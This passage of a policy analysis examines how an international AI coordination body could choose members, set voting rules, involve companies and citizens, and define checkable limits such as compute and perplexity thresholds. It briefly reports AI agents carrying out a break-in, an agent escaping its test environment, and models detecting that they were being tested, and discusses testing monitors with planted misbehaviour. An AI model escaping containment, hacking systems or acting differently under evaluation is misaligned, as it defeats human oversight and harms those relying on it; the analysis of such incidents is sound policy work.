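| Free | Argentina, Australia, Germany, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
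| Partly free | India, Singapore | Kenya, Singapore |
| Not free | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | None |
| Pass | 9 of 14 | 7 of 9 |

At least five of Pax Silica's 24 signatories would fail. If "partly free" were good enough, the whole network would pass, but Pax Silica signatories Kazakhstan, Qatar and the Emirates would still fail. A different index could be harsher. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, classes both India and Singapore as electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of being free and fair.

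What each country can contribute explains the membership better than democracy, which was neither necessary nor sufficient for joining. In Pax Silica, Kazakhstan can offer minerals, and the Gulf states can offer money and energy for data centres. Singapore has led joint tests in the network. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and Freedom House rates it free, but it endorsed the Pax Silica principles in a separate statement, probably because of its unusual diplomatic position.

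The network's result is less clear. Seven of nine passed, well above the world average, as Freedom House rates a little over four in ten countries free. But the governments that could afford an AI safety institute in 2024 were mostly rich, and most rich countries are democracies. China's absence from both groups is also inconclusive, because China is both an autocracy and America's main rival. Friendly autocracies are a better test, because a group that chose members for their shared values would exclude them even if their interests aligned, and Pax Silica admitted three.

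OpenAI has been similarly flexible. Under its 2025 plan, a country could reach the top tier by using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom, without having to hold elections. The US government would set out the principles. In May 2025, OpenAI announced the United Arab Emirates as the first partner in its programme for other countries. Lehane spoke of democratic countries after the Évian lunch, where Altman sat between President Trump and President Sisi of Egypt, which Freedom House rates "not free".

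One possible reason to work with these governments is that keeping Gulf data centres on American technology could give the United States some influence over their use. But Amodei warns that a non-democratic government could seize a large data centre on its territory and use the AI inside it for its own ends. If that is a serious danger, conditions on how members use their data centres would protect against it better than a preamble about shared values.

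An international body can apply democratic values by writing them as rules of conduct for its members. It could require members to disclose government requests to change a model's answers, as the Oversight Board recommends that companies do, and forbid the use of shared technology for mass surveillance. The United States would have to follow these rules too. China would probably refuse them, so it makes sense to make them a condition of benefits such as access to advanced models, but not of arrangements that depend on China's participation, especially the reporting of dangerous incidents.

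## Choosing members and voting rules

Each government that joins a coordination body puts its developers and data centres under the body's rules, but also adds another opinion to every decision. Most proposals use one of four memberships: a group of American allies, a core of the United States and China, a coalition of middle powers, or all members of the UN. Middle powers are states that have influence in diplomacy or technology but do not lead in frontier AI.

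### What each membership covers

According to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75% of large-scale computing power and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. An American-led group would therefore start with about 75% and could reach 85% only if every country except China joined.

| Membership | Share of computing power | Members in the example | Chance that all agree |
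|---|---|---|---|
| American allies, without China | 75% to 85% | 24, as in Pax Silica | 29% |
| US–China core | 90% | 2 | 90% |
| Middle powers | 10% at most | 20 | 36% |
| All UN members | Nearly 100% | 193 | 0.005% |

The last column illustrates how a body's size affects its chance of reaching agreement, assuming that every member has to agree, that each has a 95% chance of accepting a given proposal, and that they decide independently. Real governments put pressure on one another, so large bodies agree more often than these figures suggest. The US–China figure, however, is too high. If each of the two accepted only half of all proposals, they would agree on a quarter of them, slightly less than the figure for the group of 24.

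The step from 85% to 90% matters more than its size suggests because it changes who is left outside. Without China, the missing 15% belongs to a single country, whose developers Amodei estimates are usually within a year of the American ones. A limit on frontier development could then slow everyone except the closest rival. If the United States and China both join, the missing 10% is spread across about 190 countries, none of which is near the frontier on its own.

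Middle powers could try to change that by combining their resources. According to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, President Macron of France told the UN General Assembly in September that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open frontier model. Canada and Norway had already agreed in March to explore cooperation on computing and frontier models, in a joint statement on the Norwegian government's website (regjeringen.no, 2026).

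If every country outside the United States and China pooled all its AI computing power, together they would have 10% of the world's total, two-thirds of China's share. That might be enough for one serious developer, since five American companies sharing their country's 75% equally would have 15% each. But hospitals, universities and businesses already use much of that 10%, and a realistic coalition would include only some of these countries. Such a coalition would probably get a useful model of its own sooner than it would gain control over anyone else's models.

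Full UN membership covers almost every country, but it leaves out Taiwan, which is not a UN member, and its chip factories. All 193 member states already meet in the UN Global Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue's mandate allows for only one more session.

A body the size of the G20 is a possible compromise. The G20 has 21 members, made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It includes both the United States and China, so it would cover more than 90%. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. But the G20 works by consensus, so either of the two largest members could block an agreement.

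### Chips in one country, users in another

A developer can rent time on a supercomputer in another country, send its data there over the internet and receive the finished model back as a file. The UN panel's shares describe where supercomputers are, which may not be where their users are.

Suppose the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing power, China hosts 15% and all other countries host 10%. Suppose also that Chinese companies rent 4 of those last 10 percentage points and American companies rent 3. Counted by user, the shares become 78% for the United States, 19% for China and 3% for everyone else. A coalition of all middle powers would then cover 10% of the world's computing power by location but 3% by user, while a US–China agreement would cover 90% by location and 97% by user. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a group's apparent weight could depend on rental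 contracts.

Data-centre customers can also move their work elsewhere. If a country with large data centres joins the body and starts to inspect them, a developer can move its next training run to a country that has not joined. The body would still cover the same chips, but not the activity it wanted to see. A developer could also divide its work among several countries so that no single host country sees all of it. The American rule of November 2026 on remote use of chips is meant to address this by taking into account who the customer is as well as where the chips are.

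The right measure of a country's importance depends on what the body does. Inspectors can enter a building only with permission from the government of the country where it stands. A rule about when a company may release a model is applied by the government of the company's home country. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, might be essential to an inspectorate that counts chips but less important to a body that sets conditions on release. The measure is different again for chip production. The Netherlands has few large supercomputers, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

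### The leaders' call of September 2026

The clearest attempt to start with middle powers was the call that Finland and Norway published on 21 September 2026. It launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One of the 22 was the president of the European Commission. Other reports counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

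Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Democracy was clearly not an entry requirement.

The signatories made three requests, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in full:

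1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on what exists and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

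The third request is cautious, because an institution that can only convene states can call a meeting when a model becomes too capable but cannot stop the developer. The signatories also did not specify its members or voting rules, which probably made it easier for 20 governments to agree.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day. At the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he did not want to stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that he would have the Department of Justice watch AI instead. He also distrusts those who warn about AI, and *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him comparing them to people who warned about global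 warming. He objects to international control in general, so better drafting would probably not have persuaded him to sign.

China's absence is harder to explain. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and the third request was addressed to UN members. One guess is that China preferred to promote WAICO, which it had founded two months earlier. Another is that it disliked the first request, since outside evaluators with deep access to Chinese models would learn a lot about Chinese companies.

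When asked what a petition would change, Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that the question was fair. He answered that Norway has to use every diplomatic tool it has because a few companies in a few countries control frontier AI (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thought governments could do more on their own. He wanted every country to license AI companies and keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A middle power can do that without American or Chinese consent, although it may lose access to the companies' products.

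### Four ways to vote

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. Most of its decisions need a simple majority, and important ones need two-thirds. This treats governments equally, but the two countries with 90% of the computing power would have about 1% of the votes. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could start work anyway because it needed nothing from the American government. An inspectorate could not have done so, because it would need American permission to enter most of the data centres it had to inspect.

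The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes mostly by each member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and because the biggest decisions require 85%, it can block them alone. An AI body could weight votes by computing power instead. However, weights can be slow to change once members benefit from them. China, for example, has the world's second-largest economy but only about 6% of IMF votes. AI capacity changes faster than national income, so an AI body would need a formula that updates the weights without a new negotiation each time.

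In the UN Security Council, nine of the 15 members have to support a decision, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. This veto power makes it safer for a powerful state to join, because the other members can't bind it without its consent. But if the United States and China each had a veto in an AI body, neither would have to accept a finding against its own companies. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face in July, for example, the American government could block any response to OpenAI.

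The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus: a proposal passes if no member at the meeting formally objects. Members are more likely to follow a rule they have accepted. But consensus also gives every member a veto, which the United States used to block new judges for the WTO's appeals body. Since December 2019, that body has had too few judges to hear a case. If an AI body chose its chief inspector by consensus, one member could keep the post empty.

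A treaty can reduce these problems by specifying what happens if members fail to agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The suspected state has no say in that decision, so it needs 31 other governments to vote against the inspection. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a dispute between great powers. It is still a better starting point for AI inspections than a rule that lets a single refusal block an inspection.

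The IAEA uses another compromise, a board of 35 states with one vote each. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. An AI board could similarly reserve seats for countries with frontier developers or large data centres, while giving the other members enough seats to outvote them.

### Counting who is decisive

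Under weighted voting, a member's share of the votes may not reflect its power. Suppose votes follow computing power: 75 for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for the rest of the world, which votes as a bloc. A proposal passes if it receives a fixed number of votes, called the quota. A member is decisive in a winning combination if the combination would fall short of the quota without it. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures power by counting how often each member is decisive.

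With a quota of 80, the calculation is short.

1. The United States and China win together with 90 votes. Neither can win without the other, so both are decisive.
2. The United States and the rest of the world win with 85 votes. Both are decisive again.
3. All three win with 100 votes. Only the United States is decisive, because it can replace either partner with the other.
4. No other combination reaches 80. China and the rest have only 25 votes between them, and the United States falls five short alone.

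The United States is decisive three times, and China and the rest of the world once each. This gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the power respectively, even though China has 50% more votes than the rest of the world.

With a quota of 90, the United States and the rest of the world can no longer win together. The only winning combinations are the United States with China, and all three together. The United States and China are decisive in both. The rest of the world has 10% of the votes but no power, because its support never changes the result.

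| Votes needed | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 76 to 85 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 86 to 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 91 to 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A government negotiating for more votes should therefore look at the quota first. Small measurement errors can also change the result. If the American share is really 74 and the rest of the world's is 11, the United States and China together have 89 votes. At a quota of 90 they need the rest of the world, whose power rises from zero to a third. Nobody knows these shares to within one percentage point, and rented computing makes them even harder to measure. If a body based its votes on them, members would argue over how to measure computing because the answer would affect who controls the body.

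One apparent solution is to require two majorities, as the EU does when it counts both member states and population. Suppose a proposal needs 80 of the 100 computing votes and more than half of all states. The United States and China can no longer pass it without the rest, because they are only two countries, but the United States and the rest can still pass it without China. The United States and the rest would then each hold 50% of the power and China none, so China would have little reason to join. Raising the computing quota to 86 or more gives each of the three a veto.

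The index unrealistically treats every combination as equally likely. Many countries in the rest of the world are American allies and would sometimes vote with the United States when China would not. They also disagree with one another, so they would need their own voting rule to act as a bloc. No formula accounts for the power to leave. If the United States walked out after being outvoted, the body would lose three-quarters of its coverage.

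Different kinds of decisions should have different voting rules. Members could approve a technical standard by a large majority, and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A halt to frontier development would need the support of both the United States and China whatever the voting rule, since neither would obey an order it had voted against.

### Seats for companies

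AI companies know more than most governments about frontier models and can change them without new legislation. Their executives have started to join heads of government on international bodies. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026, has about 44 members, including heads of state, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Its priority, according to Tanner and colleagues, is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so its membership is less contentious than a regulator's.

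The Paris declaration of 9 November went further because governments and companies signed the same safety commitments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Four of these governments were missing from the September call. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

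The nine governments cover less than 10% of computing power, measured by where the chips are located. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined the declaration, so it covers several of the most important American developers even though the American government did not join. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers were absent, and the declaration sets no penalty for a company that goes back on its commitments.

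The leading companies also want an organisation of their own. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body to test the most powerful systems before release, and Altman and Amodei published plans the same summer. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with its two rivals on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

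Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA and help fund it. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

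Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". This danger is called capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It can happen without bad intentions, because a rule that applies equally to all developers can protect the larger ones from competition. A compulsory test that costs $10 million would take 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

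Hassabis had given a partial answer in July, before Gomez made the accusation. He argued that the body would need a lot of money to hire world-class experts and test models on a large scale, and that most of the money would have to come from industry. This is a good argument for making the companies pay, but it does not explain why they should have a say over the rules. A government could collect a compulsory fee from developers and give the money to an organisation whose board the developers do not choose. It could also exempt smaller developers below a threshold, as OpenAI's 2023 proposal did.

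The comparison with FINRA has two further weaknesses. A public agency with legal powers oversees FINRA, whereas CAISI depends on voluntary agreements. FINRA's authority also has limits that a dishonest member can exploit. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said it had no power to inspect. An AI body that tested only products for release would similarly miss internal systems.

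An international version would have to include companies from outside the United States, or foreign governments would reasonably see it as an American trade association. Cohere signed the Paris declaration with two of the companies Gomez had criticised, which suggests that smaller developers will accept common rules if they help to write them.

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) would give states, industry, researchers and civil society equal representation in a body that deals only with catastrophic risks. The EU would take the lead. The body would control access to application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model. Bayer calls capture a risk and relies on transparency, institutional checks and civil society to limit it.

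Equal representation would stop companies from outvoting everyone else, but it would leave governments, which alone can turn a decision into law, with a quarter of the seats. Controlling APIs would not affect models that people can download or that developers keep for their own research. Industry is also not a single group. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international slowdown, so giving all the industry seats to chief executives would leave out some of the best-informed people in the companies.

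### A global citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and have it hear from experts before it makes recommendations.

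Some argue that the AI race resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only out of fear that the others will leave. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and holding back alone is worth nothing. Each country should then hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too.

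Landemore and Tang think countries need reassurance more than they need a world government to force them. They want verification and a witness that all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators could be that witness if AI companies hire them and define the risks they look for. An assembly with no stake in the AI race might be more credible.

Having a third party confirm that a rival is holding back helps only if governments prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. If they would rather race while the rival holds back, proof of the rival's restraint makes racing more attractive. American officials who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world probably have that preference, while those who expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control do not.

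Earlier assemblies suggest that ordinary people can deal with divisive or technical subjects, and can do so quickly. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the constitution's ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing it. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed. In Taiwan, about 450 randomly chosen people met in 2024 to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Parliament passed a law against such fraud within months.

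The influence of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on how governments respond. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", but he rejected three of its 149 proposals at once, and parliament weakened others. The 150 members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. The closest precedent for a worldwide assembly is probably the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people from around the world met online and sent a declaration to the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The negotiators had no duty to reply, and the declaration had little visible effect on what they agreed.

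A global assembly on AI would start in that weaker position, because no world parliament or referendum could adopt its recommendations. If organisers distributed 100 seats by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. This would represent people equally, but the American government would be unlikely to slow its companies down on the advice of a group in which 96 members were foreigners. Some participants would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous, so others might doubt that they spoke freely. The people who chose the experts and wrote the questions would also influence the assembly's conclusions.

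An assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery would struggle to act as a witness, because confirming that a company was keeping an agreement requires seeing its training records, which companies are unlikely to show them. Chinese officials also want to know what American laboratories are doing, and an assembly cannot find that out without inspectors. It is better suited to questions of judgement, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for faster medical research. If it answered those questions before the evaluators began work, the evaluators could test against limits that neither the companies nor the two leading governments had written.

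## Setting limits that can be checked

An agreement among rivals has to limit something outsiders can measure, but the things people most want to limit are usually hard to measure from outside.

### What an agreement could limit

Governments have the most experience with thresholds based on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on duties but can keep training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

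A threshold can also cover the right companies but miss important events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. A treaty has to define the events that trigger a duty as carefully as the models that do.

Measured capability is closer to what people fear. For example, a body could test whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, and require a review or a halt if it can. Lehane wants American national rules to depend on capability too. But a developer finds out what a model can do only after at least part of the training, when there is already a model to steal or misuse. Results also vary with the testers' skill and effort, and a model may detect that it is being tested, as some agents did in the safety institutes' joint exercise.

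An agreement could instead target recursive self-improvement by limiting how much AI research AI systems do or how much compute goes into it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) bases a limit on the third. In its example, a company that spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable cuts that to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers, so it could slow down without giving up its income.

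Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but a strict limit would then restrict some of the safety work that a slowdown is supposed to allow time for.

The most ambitious option is to prohibit superintelligence altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The magazine Persuasion published another call for a ban in June 2026. Inspectors could confirm that a superintelligent system existed only after the ban had failed, so in practice a ban needs an earlier limit on compute, capability or research.

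### The arithmetic of a compute line

Developers train language models on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

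Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the EU's threshold but below a threshold of 10²⁶.

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and other researchers, estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/36 of the original compute after two years. The table applies this rate to the example. It also converts operations into H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, assuming that training uses 40% of each chip's maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

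| Years later | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 |
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
| 4 | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 |

The later rows are uncertain because nobody knows whether gains will continue at that rate. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues cited a slower rate in 2023, tenfold every two years, at which the run would still need about 1,900 chips after two years. But at either rate, a capability that once required a large data centre eventually requires only a much smaller one.

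Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of the Claude models released that year. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the disclosure that many used "considerably less" and notes that the count includes the later stages of training.

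Outsiders had generally guessed too high. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating one generation of Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶, three times the 10²⁶ threshold, but he now thinks several of them fell below it. A regulator who relied on such estimates could have examined the wrong models.

backslashN calls the figures bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than its designers thought, a secret project is easier and a pause cannot last as long. Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need more compute, and Anthropic's strongest models may be among those above the line. Since Kaplan wrote "most" rather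 than "all", that is quite possible.

Ansari cites an estimate that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models, and some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would save regulators work but exempt most of the Claude models that Kaplan described. A formula that moves the threshold in one direction every year will not solve the problem, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower it and larger training runs are a reason to raise it.

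Compute is still useful as a first filter. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, while capability scores come later. Large training runs are also hard to hide, and a compute threshold spares thousands of universities and small companies from unnecessary examination. A coordination body should use compute to choose which developers to examine first, then use tests and research records to decide what happens next. It should also be able to examine a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can under the AI Act if the model's capabilities warrant it.

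### A draft treaty for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Its title is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and Aaron Scher is the lead author. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. People could go on using existing AI applications, but the members would accept four main restrictions:

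- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let the coalition monitor them.
- Owners must register any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

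The treaty's upper limit is about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so Kaplan's figures are less of a problem for this treaty than for an agreement with a higher limit.

The chip limit supports the training limits because a group of chips small enough to escape registration could do modest experiments but would take years to reach the prohibited level. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

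Without the restriction on research, however, the treaty would become less effective over time, like any other compute limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that capping compute does not by itself pause AI development. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the model in the earlier example could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit after about two years and three months. After four years, a developer could train it in 90 days on fewer than 16 chips.

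The research ban makes the draft a halt, and it is also the hardest part to enforce. A training run at the limit needs a data centre, but a researcher can develop a new training method on paper and try it on a few chips. Inspectors would have to decide which mathematics and computer science was dangerous, and governments would have to punish people for publishing it. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their strongest argument is that if the danger is as great as they think and safety work will take many years, a limit on training runs alone will stop working too soon.

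The halt is meant to be temporary. Finke quotes one of the draft's conditions for ending it, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. But "consensus" is vague, so a government that wanted to resume could declare the question settled while its rival found scientists who disagreed.

### OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would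 depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. As an example, they say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this eight days earlier. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Researchers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, which is lower when the model's predictions are better.

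The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each figure into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
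| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, still to come |

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. If one developer needs 10²⁶ operations to reach a score and another needs a tenth of that, a perplexity limit applies equally to both models. This is why a researcher at METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, called it "directionally much better than just compute", as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

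But perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. According to thezvi, OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. In that time the company taught its models to reason through long problems, and they improved enormously. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would be a poor safeguard if the next large advance also came from training after pretraining.

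The scores are also hard to compare across companies, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. OpenAI will not want to give that code to Google or a Chinese developer, and Google has no reason to accept a test that OpenAI wrote. A coordination body would need its own collection of unpublished text, in several languages, and a secure place to run the test. It could remove one source of disagreement by scoring predictions per character rather than per token.

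Deciding where to set the limit would be even harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki's expectations for 0.68 to 0.70 are an informed guess by someone who can see the next models, but a treaty would need a stronger basis for choosing 0.70 over 0.72. OpenAI also used only a small amount of unseen text, so even the shape of its curve may be partly measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects.

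Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss excellent for research, including forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks an agreement would need other measures to make up for its weaknesses as a limit. The exchange was valuable in itself. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic still published its own.

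OpenAI has not set a first limit. Constantin notes that OpenAI also has not decided who would check the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair of the proposal as it stands, because a company that sets its own threshold and judges its own safeguards can always decide that it may continue. A moving limit could still bind a company if somebody else set the starting point and judged the evidence.

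Some of that evidence could be concrete. Suppose evaluators plant 300 examples of forbidden behaviour in an AI company's records and its monitors catch them all. The evaluators could then be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of such cases, since a system that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. The result would apply only to the kinds of behaviour the evaluators planted, and a more capable model might misbehave in ways they had not imagined. Still, it would give the two sides something more specific to debate than whether safeguards are "sufficient".

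Finke examines the same problem for governments and finds a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking. An end date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Applied to OpenAI's proposal, this could mean holding every company at the level of today's strongest model for a year while independent evaluators write the monitoring test. If the evaluators failed to agree on a test, the limit would need to stay in place, because otherwise companies would have an incentive to delay the work.

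### Ways to check

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The methods that a treaty between rivals needs most, such as meters on chips and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature. The table uses these ratings for the hardware each approach relies on.

| Method | What it shows | What it reveals | Readiness |
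|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a developer says it trained, and with how much compute | As much as the form asks for | Supporting cloud records are currently deployable |
| Chip registers | Who has how many chips, and where | Customers and the size of their projects | Identity checks on cloud customers are near-term |
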